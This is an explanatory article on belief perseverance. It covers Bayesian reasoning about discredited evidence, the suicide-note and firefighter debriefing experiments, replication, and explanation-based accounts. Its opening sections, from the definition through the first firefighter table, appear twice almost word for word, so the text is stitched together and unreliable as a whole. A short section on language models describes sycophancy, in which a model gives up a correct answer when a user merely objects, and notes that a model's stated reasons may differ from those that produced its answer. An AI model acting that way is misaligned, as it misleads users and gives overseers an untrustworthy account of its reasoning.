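# Belief perseverance after evidence is discredited

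## What it means for a belief to outlast its evidence

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep a belief, wholly or in part, after learning that the evidence that produced it is worthless. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by giving people invented evidence, telling them it was invented, and then asking what they still believe.

In a typical case, a student tries to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and the experimenter tells her that she did very well. He later explains that he fixed her score before she started, and that she would have got the same score by guessing. She understands and accepts this, but still rates her ability at the task as high. The case is modelled on an experiment that Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) reported in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. According to *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter written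 for intelligence analysts, one participant credited her success to her empathetic personality and to what she had learned from the writings of a novelist who killed himself, both of which she still had after the score turned out to be meaningless.

Belief here has its ordinary sense, which Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) describe in *Belief* as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Belief also comes in degrees. The student might think it 30% or 63% likely that she has a talent for spotting fake notes, and most of what follows concerns how much that probability should change.

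### Discrediting and counterevidence

The experimenter's admission discredits the student's score. Discrediting evidence means showing that it has no value, without offering any evidence for the opposite conclusion. The admission gives her no evidence about whether she is bad at the task. If he had instead given her a second stack, scored it honestly, and found that she got most of the notes wrong, she would have counterevidence, which is new evidence that the belief itself is false.

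Discrediting the evidence for a belief and presenting evidence against it both give a person reason to doubt the belief, so people easily confuse them. Everyday complaints about stubborn believers are mostly about counterevidence, as when someone still believes a prophet after the predicted date for the end of the world has passed. Some writers call that belief perseverance too. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) uses a narrower definition from an encyclopedia of social psychology, in which the new information undercuts "the basis of that belief".

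The narrower usage makes it easier to judge whether someone has changed their mind too little. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, point out that this judgment requires knowing how much change a challenge warrants. For most challenges, observers know only that the person should change their mind somewhat. But Anderson and colleagues argue that if all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be fictitious, most judges would agree that the belief should return to what it was before the person saw that evidence.

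### How far the belief should fall

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer and shows why. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

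The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the student starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that she has the talent. On an honest test, 80% of people with the talent would get a high score like hers, and 20% of people without it would. The score is four times as likely if she has the talent, so the odds that she has it rise from 0.43 to 1.71, a probability of 63%. Equivalently, out of 100 students like her, 24 of the 30 with the talent and 14 of the 70 without it would get the high score, so 24 of the 38 high scorers, or 63%, would have the talent.

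Now the experimenter admits that he assigned the high scores by tossing a coin. Students with and without the talent each had a 50% chance of a high score, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a high score doesn't change the odds that a student has the talent. Among the 100 students, 15 with the talent and 35 without it have high scores, so the probability that a high scorer has the talent is still 30%.

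Worthless evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so after total discrediting a belief should return to its baseline, which is what people believe when they never saw the evidence. This assumes that the student trusts the admission and learned nothing else of value along the way, which may not be true. The baseline can also be wrong. If she has the talent, 30% is further from the truth than 63%, but she should still go back to 30% because she no longer has any reason for a higher estimate.

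Suppose she lowers her belief only to 45%. The score had raised it by 33 points, and 15 of those points remain. The share remaining, meaning the part of the evidence's original effect that survives discrediting, is 15 out of 33, or about 45%, which matches her belief only by coincidence. In odds terms, she is treating a coin toss as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

Counterevidence fits into the same formula with a ratio below 1. Suppose a poor result like hers on an honest retest is only a quarter as likely for a talented student as for an untalented one. If the first score had been genuine, the two results would cancel and she would be back at 30%, which is also where discrediting alone should leave her. If the first score was decided by a coin toss but the retest is real, she should drop to about 10%. Researchers who measure only whether belief fell cannot distinguish these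 situations, so it matters exactly what they told people.

The share remaining depends on the scale used to measure belief. In the student's case the difference is small. The share is 45% in percentage points and 47% in log odds, a scale on which equally strong pieces of evidence move belief by equal steps. The difference is larger when the evidence is very strong. Evidence a hundred times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false would take her from 30% to 98%. If she then fell back to 64%, half of the movement in percentage points would remain, but only about 31% of the movement in log odds. Many experiments use rating scales or estimates that are not probabilities, so the odds formula does not apply directly to their numbers. On every scale, though, a share of zero means that the belief has returned to its baseline.

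### Measuring what remains

Researchers usually study belief perseverance with debriefing experiments, which give people invented evidence, tell them it was invented, and then measure what they believe. Some add a process debriefing, which also explains belief perseverance and warns people that it may affect them. Calculating the share of the evidence's effect that remains requires a baseline, which researchers commonly get in one of two ways. Siebert and Siebert asked their 251 participants for their opinions before showing them any misinformation. Others recruit a control group that never sees the evidence. The baseline also serves as an ethical test because, according to *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, a debriefing that does not remove the effects of harmful content leaves participants worse off than if they had not taken part.

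A neater design avoids the baseline. The experimenters invent evidence pointing in opposite directions and give each version to a different group, chosen at random. Then:

share remaining = gap between the groups after discrediting ÷ gap between the groups without discrediting

Anderson and colleagues had Stanford undergraduates read about two firefighters, one successful and one a failure, along with each man's supposed answers to a test of risk taking. For some students the successful firefighter was the risk taker, and for others he was the cautious one. Some of the students then learned that the evidence was fictitious. Afterward, all the students estimated what percentage of risky answers good and bad firefighters give in general. The scores below are the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, so a positive score means the student thinks risk takers make better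 firefighters.

| What the invented evidence suggested | Not debriefed | Debriefed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk takers do better | +51.8 | +36.0 |
| Cautious people do better | −14.2 | −1.3 |
| Gap between the groups | 66.0 | 37.3 |

The share remaining is 37.3 divided by 66.0, or 57%. Anderson and colleagues did not compute this figure, but it follows from their averages. On their two other measures, predictions about new trainees and about new test questions, the share is about 70%.

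They also had a control group, which read nothing about either man's success and averaged +25.5, so students already leaned towards thinking that risk takers do better. Measured from that baseline, 40% of the effect remained in the group whose evidence favoured risk takers and 68% in the group whose evidence favoured caution. The 57% figure pools the two groups. I would put more weight on the pooled figure because the control group had only ten people, who came to separate sessions, whereas the other students were randomly assigned their evidence.

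## What it means for a belief to outlast its evidence

Belief perseverance is the tendency to keep all or part of a belief after learning that the evidence that produced it is worthless. Psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by giving people invented evidence, telling them it was invented, and then asking what they still believe.

In a typical case, a student tries to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and the experimenter tells her that she did very well. He later explains that he fixed her score before she started, and that she would have got the same score by guessing. She understands and accepts this, but still rates her ability at the task as high. The case is based on an experiment reported by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) in *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*. According to *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, a chapter written for intelligence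 analysts, one participant credited her success to her empathetic personality and to what she had learned from the writings of a novelist who died by suicide. She still had that personality and knowledge after the score turned out to mean nothing.

This section uses "belief" in its ordinary sense, which *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) describes as the attitude people have when they regard something as true. Belief also comes in degrees. The student might think it 30% or 63% likely that she has a talent for spotting fake notes, and the question is how far that number should move.

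### Discrediting and counterevidence

The experimenter's admission discredits the student's score. Discrediting a piece of evidence means showing that it has no value, without giving evidence for the opposite conclusion. The admission gives her no evidence that she is bad at the task. If he had instead given her a second stack, scored it honestly, and found that she got most of the notes wrong, she would have counterevidence, which is new evidence that the belief itself is false.

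Learning that the evidence for a belief has been discredited and learning of evidence against the belief can both be reasons to doubt it, so people easily confuse the two. Everyday complaints about stubborn believers are mostly about counterevidence, as when someone still believes a prophet after the predicted date for the end of the world has passed. Some writers call that belief perseverance too. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, use a narrower definition from an encyclopedia of social psychology, in which the new information undercuts "the basis of that belief".

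The narrower usage makes it easier to judge how much a belief should change. Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980), in *Perseverance of Social Theories*, point out that nobody can accuse a person of changing their mind too little without knowing how much change the challenge warrants. For most challenges, an observer can say only that the person should move somewhat. But if all the evidence behind a belief turns out to be fictitious, they argue, most judges would agree that the belief should return to what it was before the person saw that evidence.

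### How far the belief should fall

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer and shows why. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

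The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose the student starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that she has the talent. On an honest test, 80% of people with the talent would get a high score like hers, and so would 20% of people without it. Out of 100 students like her, 30 would have the talent, and 24 of them would get a high score. The other 70 would lack it, and 14 of them would get a high score anyway. Since 24 of the 38 high scorers have the talent, her score raises the probability that she has it from 30% to 63%.

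Now the experimenter admits that he handed out high scores by tossing a coin. Talented and untalented students each had a 50% chance of a high score, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a high score doesn't change the odds that a student has the talent. Among the 100 students, 15 with the talent and 35 without it have high scores, so 30% of the high scorers have the talent, the same share as in the whole group.

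Totally discredited evidence has a likelihood ratio of 1, so a belief based on it should return to its baseline, which is what people believe when they never saw the evidence. This assumes that the student trusts the admission and learned nothing else of value along the way, which may not be true. The baseline can also be wrong. If she does have the talent, 30% is further from the truth than 63%, but she should still go back to 30% because she no longer has any reason to be more confident.

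Suppose she comes down only to 45%. The score raised her belief by 33 points, and 15 of them remain. The share remaining, meaning the part of the evidence's original effect that survives discrediting, is 15 out of 33, or 45%, which matches her belief only by coincidence. In odds terms, she is treating a coin toss as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

Whether the student was wrong to stop at 45% depends on how completely the evidence was discredited. If the experimenter had admitted only to some sloppy scoring, so that the likelihood ratio fell from 4 to 2, the right answer would have been 46%, and her 45% would have been almost exactly right. *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence* makes the related point that evidence is rarely discredited as completely outside the laboratory as inside it.

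Counterevidence fits into the same formula with a ratio below 1. Suppose she does poorly on an honest retest, and such a result is only a quarter as likely for a talented student as for an untalented one. If her first score was genuine, the two results cancel and the probability that she is talented should return to 30%, the same as if the first score had been discredited and she had taken no retest. If the first score was decided by a coin toss, the poor retest should lower the probability to about 10%.

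The share remaining depends on the scale used to measure belief. The difference is small in the student's case, where the share is 45% in percentage points and 47% in log odds, a scale on which equally strong pieces of evidence move belief by equal steps. With very strong evidence, the difference can be large. Evidence a hundred times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false would take her from 30% to 98%. If she then fell back to 64%, half of the movement in percentage points would remain, but only about 31% of the movement in log odds. Many experiments use rating scales or estimates that are not probabilities, so the odds formula does not apply directly to their numbers. On every scale, though, a share of zero means that the belief is back at its baseline.

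### Measuring what remains

Researchers usually study belief perseverance with debriefing experiments, in which they give people invented evidence, tell them it was invented, and then measure what they believe. Some add a process debriefing, which also explains belief perseverance and warns people that it may affect them. Measuring how much of the evidence's effect remains requires a baseline. Siebert and Siebert asked their 251 participants for their opinions before showing them any misinformation. Another common method is to recruit a control group that never sees the evidence. The baseline also serves as an ethical test because, according to *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, a debriefing that fails to remove the effects of harmful content leaves people worse off than if they had never taken part.

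Another design does without the baseline. The experimenters invent evidence pointing in opposite directions and give each version to a different group, chosen at random. Then:

share remaining = gap between the groups after discrediting ÷ gap between the groups without discrediting

Anderson and colleagues had Stanford undergraduates read about a successful firefighter and an unsuccessful one, along with each man's supposed answers to a test of risk taking. For some students the successful firefighter was the risk taker, and for others he was the cautious one. Some of the students then learned that the evidence was fictitious. Finally, all of them estimated what percentage of answers would be risky for good firefighters in general and for bad ones. The scores below are the estimate for good firefighters minus the estimate for bad ones, so a positive number means the students thought risk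 takers do better.

| What the invented evidence suggested | Not debriefed | Debriefed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk takers do better | +51.8 | +36.0 |
| Cautious people do better | −14.2 | −1.3 |
| Gap between the groups | 66.0 | 37.3 |

The share remaining is 37.3 divided by 66.0, or 57%. Anderson and colleagues did not compute this figure, but it follows from their averages. On their two other measures, predictions about new trainees and about new test questions, the share is about 70%.

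They also had a control group, which learned nothing about either man's success. It averaged +25.5, so students without the evidence already leaned towards thinking that risk takers do better. Measured from that baseline, 40% of the effect remained in the group whose evidence favoured risk takers and 68% in the group whose evidence favoured caution. The 57% pools the two groups. The pooled figure is probably more reliable, because the control group had only ten people, who came to separate sessions, whereas everyone else was randomly assigned their evidence.

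Random assignment also makes the standard hard to dispute. Two groups that differ only in which fiction they read should have a gap of about zero between them once they know it was fiction. As Anderson and colleagues put it, the true relationship cannot be both more positive and more negative than the students first believed. But the estimate is imprecise because the groups were small, with ten students in each group that kept its evidence and twenty in each group that lost it. The drop after debriefing was not statistically significant on the three measures combined, so the 57% could easily be too low.

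### Partial falls, lingering inferences and backfire

In belief perseverance, a belief usually falls only part of the way after its evidence is discredited, like the student's 45%. Two other findings are often called belief perseverance too.

The continued influence effect is the use of a retracted claim in later inferences. In an example from *The continued influence effect and situation models*, participants read a news report about a waterworks that shut down because of dead fish in the water. They read that a company dumped toxic chemicals there, and then that there was no evidence against the company and that it had complied with all standards. Many still agree that the company should take responsibility. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures* reports that the effect also appears in people who demonstrably remember the correction, so forgetting alone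 does not explain it.

Studies of belief perseverance and of the continued influence effect differ partly in method. According to Siebert and Siebert, perseverance studies retract information on a topic and then ask for people's opinion of the topic, while the traditional continued-influence study tells a story in small pieces, retracts one, and asks open questions about what happened. They add that newer continued-influence studies are moving away from this format, which makes the two literatures harder to distinguish.

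The backfire effect is the much stronger claim that a correction makes people believe a falsehood more than they did before. For the student, that would mean going from 63% to, say, 70% after hearing that her score was a coin toss, a share remaining of 121%. Researchers dispute how often this happens, if it happens at all, and *Vaccination against misinformation* cites studies on both sides. Evidence for perseverance is not evidence for backfire, because a student who drops from 63% to 45% has persevered even though the correction weakened her belief.

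### Training, context and written reasons

The same questions arise for language models, though they work differently from people. A language model is a neural network that takes in text, computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, adds one to the text, and repeats. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, to make the text in an enormous collection more probable. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of texts. Once people are using the model, its parameters normally stay fixed, but its context varies. The context is the text the model processes when it answers, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, any documents, and the model's own earlier replies.

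A false claim can reach a model through conversation or through training, and retracting it works differently in each case. In a conversation, the user can add a message explaining that the claim was invented, and the model then computes its answer from a context that contains both the claim and the retraction. In training, the effects of the false text on the parameters are mixed with the effects of everything else, and the model has no record of the source of what it learned. Developers can put a warning next to the false text before training, or train the model further on corrections afterwards.

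Baselines are easier to get for language models than for people. A researcher can ask the same model the same question in a fresh conversation without the evidence, or ask a copy that never trained on the false text, but a person who has read a case file cannot be made to forget it. Experiments can measure a model's answers, or the probabilities it assigns to them, without settling the harder question of whether it has beliefs in the full human sense.

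A model can also be wrong to change its answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to a user's view without being given a reason. If a user just says "I don't think that's right" and the model abandons a correct answer, it may look open-minded. But unless the user was likely to know, the objection was little evidence of an error, because it was about as probable whether the answer was right or wrong.

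Many models also write out reasons before or after they answer. Reasons written first become part of the context and can affect the answer, but do not necessarily do so. The reason a person or model gives for an answer (the stated reason) may differ from the reason that produced it (the working reason). Suppose a model cites a report, the user shows that the report is a forgery, and the answer stays the same. The model may be holding on to a conclusion that has lost its support, or the report may never have affected the answer.

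## The debriefing experiments

Debriefing began as an ethical safeguard. By the 1960s psychologists often deceived the people they studied. Miketta (2018), in *The Perseverance of Adverse Experimental Effects After Post-Experimental Debriefings and Interventions*, cites figures showing that the share of *Journal of Personality* studies using deception rose from 23.8% in 1948 to 43.9% in 1963. In 1963 Stanley Milgram published his study of obedience, in which he led people to believe they were giving a stranger electric shocks. The psychologist Diana Baumrind argued that he had probably harmed them, and Milgram answered that he had debriefed them. According to Miketta, his answer contains the first published use of the word in psychology.

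Milgram's defence assumed that debriefing works. Walster, Berscheid, Abrahams and colleagues tested this in *Effectiveness of debriefing following deception experiments* (1967). They gave students false reports about how sociable they were, told them that the reports were false, and found that the reports still slightly affected how the students saw themselves. Greenspan and Loftus (2021), in *What happens after debriefing?*, review this early work and conclude that standard debriefings generally did not fully correct the effects of several kinds of deception.

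### Fixed scores on suicide notes

Ross, Lepper and Hubbard treated the effect that remained after debriefing as a finding about belief as well as a problem for ethics committees. They ran one experiment with 60 high-school students and another with 144 undergraduates, all female. Each participant read 25 pairs of suicide notes, one real and one fake, and tried to pick the real note in each pair. The experimenters described the task as a test of social sensitivity and empathy. *Belief Perseverance*, a summary on a popular psychology website, gives the predetermined scores as 10, 17 or 24 right out of 25. Greenspan and Loftus add that participants were told they had done worse than the average student, about as well, or better.

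A real score of 24 would have been overwhelming evidence of skill, because someone guessing on every pair gets 24 or more right about once in 1.3 million attempts. A score of 10 is much weaker evidence, since a guesser scores that low about one time in five, but the participants also heard that it was below average.

Some participants then received what Ross and colleagues call an "outcome" debriefing, in which the experimenter admitted that he had picked the score at random. They accepted this, but Anderson and colleagues report that the score still heavily influenced how they rated their ability and how well they expected to do in future. Low scores had this effect as well as high ones, so a wish to think well of oneself cannot be the whole explanation.

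In the undergraduate experiment, observers watched an "actor", the person doing the task, receive her score and overheard the experimenter debrief her. Like the actors, the observers kept much of their original impression of her. An actor might remember feeling sure of her choices, which would be some private evidence of talent that the debriefing did not address. An observer had no access to that feeling and no self-esteem at stake.

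Ross and colleagues also tried a process debriefing and report that it generally eliminated the false self-perceptions. Their summary does not establish whether it also eliminated the observers' impressions of someone else.

It is also unclear how much a process debriefing changes what people believe and how much it changes only what they report. If an experimenter tells people that others in their position go on overrating themselves, and then asks them to rate themselves, they can easily work out which answer would show that they had been listening. An outcome debriefing puts some of the same pressure on them, though, and the perseverance effect survived it.

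### The firefighter experiment, step by step

Anderson, Lepper and Ross wanted to know whether general theories persist as impressions of a particular person do, and whether they persist even when the original evidence was weak. Their first experiment includes each step of the standard design.

Seventy Stanford undergraduates took part, two to eight at a time. Ten were the control group, and the researchers randomly assigned the other sixty to different booklets. The experimenter did not know who had which booklet. If the groups differ only in their booklets, any difference in their final beliefs must be due to the booklets or chance.

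**Invented evidence.** The booklets gave each firefighter's success or failure, personal details irrelevant to the job (such as hobbies and marital status), and his answers to five items from a "Risky-Conservative Choice Test". Each item was a dilemma with a risky option and a cautious one, and each answer was a short paragraph the firefighter had supposedly written. Two cases are very weak evidence for a theory about firefighters in general, but Anderson and colleagues chose them deliberately because people often form everyday theories on about that much evidence.

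Before the debriefing, students rated the relationship between risk-taking and success in the two cases on a scale from −50 (highly negative) to +50 (highly positive). Students who had read about a successful risk-taker gave an average rating of about +34, and those with the opposite booklet reported a clear negative relationship. Without these ratings, a small difference after debriefing could mean that the students had never noticed the pattern. All sixty then wrote a one-page explanation of the relationship they had found. Anderson and colleagues expected the writing to strengthen perseverance and tested this in a second experiment.

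The check creates a possible problem, because people who have written down an opinion may stick to it for consistency. Anderson and colleagues reply that students were asked only what the two cases showed, not what they believed about firefighters in general. They also cite an earlier study by Anderson and Ross that used the same materials without the check and still found significant perseverance.

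Two thirds of the sixty students then read a detailed written debriefing. In it, the experimenters said that they had randomly assigned students to a positive or a negative relationship, had made up information to fit, and did not know the true relationship. They told some students that the men's success and failure were invented, and others that the test answers were. Either version removes all support for a link between the two, and which version students read made no consistent difference.

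The experimenters also told students that they were asking more questions to see whether students' personal theories had influenced how they did the task, and urged them to answer from their own beliefs and not from the invented cases. These instructions make it harder to argue that students thought they were supposed to keep using the booklet. However, they also implied that each student had a personal theory, which might have led a few to report a firmer opinion than they held.

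Students answered the final questions anonymously so that they wouldn't worry about looking inconsistent or gullible. They estimated how often good and bad firefighters choose the risky option. They also predicted which of four new trainees would succeed, given one test answer from each, and estimated how good and bad firefighters would answer five new dilemmas. These last two tasks measured whether students would apply the theory to new cases.

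**Comparison with a baseline.** The control group answered the same questions without learning which firefighter had succeeded, and wrote no explanation.

Afterwards the experimenters questioned the students to check whether they had understood and believed the debriefing. All of them could describe it accurately, and none expressed any doubt that it was true. They said that the relationship they had examined simply seemed to be the correct one. A student whose booklet favoured risk takers predicted that the experiment would fail because it would be "impossible to convince anybody that the true relationship is negative", although the students with the other booklet had already come to believe that it was.

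### How much of the theory remained

The table gives the average score in each group. Positive scores mean that students thought risk takers make better firefighters. The new-trainee score runs from −4 to +4, and the other two run from −100 to +100. The last column gives the share remaining, calculated as before from the gaps between the groups.

| Measure | Risk takers do better, not debriefed | Risk takers do better, debriefed | Cautious people do better, not debriefed | Cautious people do better, debriefed | Control | Share remaining |
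|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky answers by good and bad firefighters | +51.8 | +36.0 | −14.2 | −1.3 | +25.5 | 57% |
| Predictions about new trainees | +1.4 | +1.1 | −2.0 | −1.3 | +0.2 | 71% |
| Answers to new dilemmas | +41.8 | +31.7 | −10.9 | −5.5 | +19.4 | 71% |
| Number of students | 10 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 | |

Anderson and colleagues ran their main tests on a composite of the three measures, which they put on a common scale and added up. They showed the composite averages in a chart without printing the numbers, but the size of the gaps follows from their test statistics. For two groups, the F statistic is the squared gap, in standard deviations, divided by the sum of one over each group's size. The groups that kept their evidence had ten students each and an F of 20.21:

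gap = √(20.21 × (1/10 + 1/10)) = 2.01 standard deviations

The debriefed groups had twenty students each and an F of 17.43:

gap = √(17.43 × (1/20 + 1/20)) = 1.32 standard deviations

So about 66% of the effect remained on the composite. The F for the drop caused by debriefing, calculated from these gaps, is 1.59, the same figure Anderson and colleagues report. This is reassuring because the article's electronic reprint has scanning errors in several of its statistics.

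By the usual standards, a gap of 1.32 standard deviations is very large. The average student who had read one discredited booklet was further towards risk taking than about nine in ten of those who had read the other. The share of the original gap that remained is much less certain than the existence of a gap. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the same statistics, is roughly 30% to 130%. Anderson and colleagues concluded from the lack of a statistically significant drop that the theories survived "virtually intact". The data are equally compatible with a loss of two thirds, and the best single estimate is a loss of one third.

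After debriefing, students whose evidence favoured caution averaged −1.3 (top row of the table), which amounts to believing that there is no relationship. The control group averaged +25.5, which suggests that people already had an opinion about firefighters, so the debriefed students were still well below where they would probably have been without the booklet. On all three measures the control group falls between the two debriefed groups, as expected if both groups kept part of what they had learned.

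The baseline, which is the control students' average, is too uncertain to support a more precise conclusion. These students came to separate sessions and heard slightly different instructions. The shares measured from this baseline are 40% and 68% on the first measure, 75% and 68% on the second, and 55% and 82% on the third, with no consistent pattern. On the first measure, the two shares would be equal if the baseline were about 15 instead of 25.5. If answers on that measure were about as spread out as on the composite, a ten-person average would have a standard error of about 10 points, so a baseline that low is quite possible.

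### Discrediting without a confession

One weakness of laboratory debriefings is that the person who discredits the evidence is the person who lied about it. Greenspan and Loftus note that participants may suspect the debriefing is setting them up for another deception. If so, they could be keeping some of the original belief out of reasonable distrust. The students in the firefighter study voiced no such suspicion, but discrediting the evidence in some other way would be a better test.

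According to Anderson and colleagues, two studies from the same research group used more applied settings and more naturalistic ways of discrediting the evidence. Jennings, Lepper and Ross (1981) studied people's impressions of how persuasive they are. Lepper, Ross and Lau (1986) had high-school students learn to solve reasoning problems from either a clear film or a confusing one, so the students really did succeed or fail. Some of them then watched the other film, which showed them that the quality of the teaching could explain their results. In both studies, the false impressions persisted after the evidence for them was discredited.

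The classroom study is closer to ordinary life, where people more often learn that a test was unfair than that someone invented the result. It is also harder to interpret, because students who watched the clear film had probably learned more, which would justify some of their extra confidence. Scores that an experimenter picks at random avoid this problem.

### Stronger debriefings

An outcome debriefing tells people that their score was false, but it can leave them thinking that the test was real. In *The perseverance effect in the debriefing paradigm*, McFarland, Cheam and Buehler (2007) found that participants who learned only that their feedback was false still showed perseverance. The effect disappeared when the experimenters also told them that the test was bogus. This revised outcome debriefing worked without explaining belief perseverance to participants, so it is less open to the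 objection that they were simply giving the expected answer.

Telling students that the test itself is invalid may work because it removes more of the evidence. A student who thinks the test is valid can still wonder what her true score was, and may reason that she would have done well. If she knows the test measures nothing, neither the false score nor her true one is evidence of her ability.

Miketta later tried a revised outcome debriefing on people who had been left out of a virtual ball-tossing game, apparently by other players. It did not significantly reduce the effect on their mood, and some aftereffects lasted for several hours. In five other studies, she gave people threatening negative feedback about themselves. Debriefing did not undo the harm to their well-being, and participants still reported unwanted aftereffects a day or more later. A pooled analysis of the five studies gave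 the same result. Miketta and Friese (2019) published this work as a journal article, *Debriefed but still troubled?*

The conflict with McFarland and colleagues may be smaller than it looks, because a person can fully accept that the other players were not real and still feel bad about what happened. As a comparison, Miketta's thesis also showed people distressing film clips without deceiving them, and some aftereffects remained three weeks later, although there was no false belief for a debriefing to remove. Her studies are strong evidence that debriefing does not restore people to the state they arrived in, but weaker evidence that people go on believing what they have learned is false.

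Memory can also persist without belief. Greenspan and Loftus describe a study in which researchers led people to think they had taken a hot air balloon ride as children. After the debriefing, 38% of those who had formed a false memory no longer believed the ride had happened but still had some memory of it. One said, "But I really still have images of the balloon." Only one person still both remembered the ride and believed it had happened.

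Greenspan and Loftus's own experiments concern false details about something people had really seen. In the first, 373 students watched a 45-second video of a theft and then answered questions, some of which contained false suggestions. A question might, for example, mention a woman's red jacket when the jacket was grey. A research assistant debriefed some of the students in person, but about a week later some of them still endorsed the false details. The second experiment, with 439 people online, compared a typical debriefing with an enhanced one that included more information about the misinformation and how memory errors occur. The false details had no remaining effect when the enhanced debriefing named and described them.

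This result suggests why some debriefings fail. If people learn that a study contained misinformation but not which details were false, they cannot tell which memories to discard. Some of what looks like perseverance may therefore be a lack of information. That doesn't explain the firefighter experiment, where students knew exactly what the experimenters had invented.

Debriefing can also make people warier in general, which complicates follow-up studies. *Fool me twice* (2020) followed up 630 people six months after they had seen fabricated political news stories in an experiment. Greenspan and Loftus cite the finding that people who had been through such a study and its debriefing were less likely to fall for other fake stories. If someone's belief in a discredited claim has weakened months later, part of the change may come from this general caution.

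### How well the effect has replicated

Researchers have found the basic result many times. Anderson, Lepper and Ross found it again in their second experiment, with 60 students, although debriefing did significantly weaken the theories in that experiment. The effect also appears with self-assessments, impressions of other people and theories about a profession, and with evidence ranging from a near-perfect test score to two short case studies. McFarland, Cheam and Buehler reproduced it independently of the original group, more than thirty years after the suicide-note experiments, and showed that it depends on the kind of debriefing.

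Some papers that use the term "belief perseverance" do not test whether beliefs survive after their evidence is discredited, so counting them all would overestimate how often this has been tested. Miketta cites twenty publications as illustrations of belief perseverance, but at least three are about something else. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave people new, mixed evidence about the death penalty and did not discredit anything. Johnson and Seifert (1994) studied the continued influence effect, and Nyhan and Reifler (2010) are known for the backfire effect.

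There appears to be no published preregistered direct replication of either Ross, Lepper and Hubbard's experiments or Anderson, Lepper and Ross's. In such a study, researchers would publicly commit to their methods and analysis before collecting data, and would repeat the original procedure as closely as possible. McFarland and colleagues' study is a replication in the looser sense that it tested the same idea. The lack of a preregistered direct replication matters because the original groups were small, and journals have tended to publish small studies when their results were significant, which exaggerates the average published effect.

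The effect is unlikely to be due to chance, because the gap between the debriefed firefighter groups was large and researchers have found similar results many times. The share of belief that typically remains is much less certain. If the original gaps were accurate, a replication with four groups of about 125 students would estimate that share to within about 15 percentage points.

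## Why discredited beliefs persist

The students in the firefighter experiment knew that the experimenters had made up the two case studies, yet they kept roughly two thirds of their belief in the theory they had drawn from them. Psychologists have offered three main accounts of this. On the explanation account, people think up a reason why the claim would be true, and that reason still seems convincing after the evidence is discredited. On the denial account, a claim keeps influencing people's answers even while they remember that it was denied. On the motive account, people keep the belief because they want to.

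All three explanations could be partly right. They make different predictions about which beliefs should persist, in whom, and what should dislodge them, and researchers have tested some of these predictions.

### Explanations that outlive their evidence

Anderson and colleagues favour the explanation account. They assume that people who notice a striking fact look for its cause. People choose a cause because it explains the fact, but the cause doesn't depend on the fact afterwards. Their example is a scientist who has explained why early humans might have lived in a certain region. If the fossils that prompted this turn out to be worthless as evidence, her reasons (a mild climate, say) are as good as before, and she still believes that people probably lived there.

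Students in the firefighter experiments easily explained the link their booklet suggested between risk taking and success. Those whose booklet favoured risk takers often described a successful firefighter who braved great danger to save people from a burning building, while his unsuccessful colleague played safe and stood by. Those with the other booklet described a successful firefighter who weighed the risks before he acted, and an unsuccessful colleague who rushed in and endangered everyone. Both explanations are plausible and neither relies on the two case studies, so discrediting the case studies does not undermine either one.

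The account also depends on people not thinking up the opposite story after the debriefing. If they did, the two stories would roughly cancel out. Anderson and colleagues argue that people try to explain something only when a salient or unexpected event prompts them to, and a debriefing doesn't present one.

If this is right, people who have written out an explanation should keep more of a discredited belief than people who have not. Anderson and colleagues tested this in their second experiment, with the same booklets and sixty students in six groups of ten. A third of the students wrote a one-page explanation of the relationship and then read a debriefing. Another third read the debriefing without any mention of explanations. The rest neither wrote an explanation nor read a debriefing. The debriefing was more complete than the one in the first experiment, because it told students that the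 experimenters had invented the men's success and their test answers and had paired the two at random.

The table shows the difference between students who had read that risk takers do better and students who had read that cautious people do better. The last row combines the three measures and is in standard deviations, calculated from the article's F statistics as for the first experiment.

| Measure | Gap, not debriefed | Gap, explained then debriefed | Gap, debriefed only | Share remaining, explained | Share remaining, not explained |
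|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky answers by good and bad firefighters | 111.4 | 74.3 | 53.5 | 67% | 48% |
| Predictions about new trainees | 5.2 | 3.8 | 0.8 | 73% | 15% |
| Answers to new dilemmas | 80.6 | 67.6 | 36.0 | 84% | 45% |
| Composite | 5.02 | 3.73 | 1.96 | 74% | 39% |

Writing an explanation nearly doubled the share of the theory that survived debriefing. On the composite, the gaps in the two debriefed conditions differed by 1.77 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.5 to 3.0), so the effect is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. As in the first experiment, F values calculated from the composite gaps match the others in the article, which are 7.86 for the effect of explaining and 23.31 for the effect of debriefing without an explanation.

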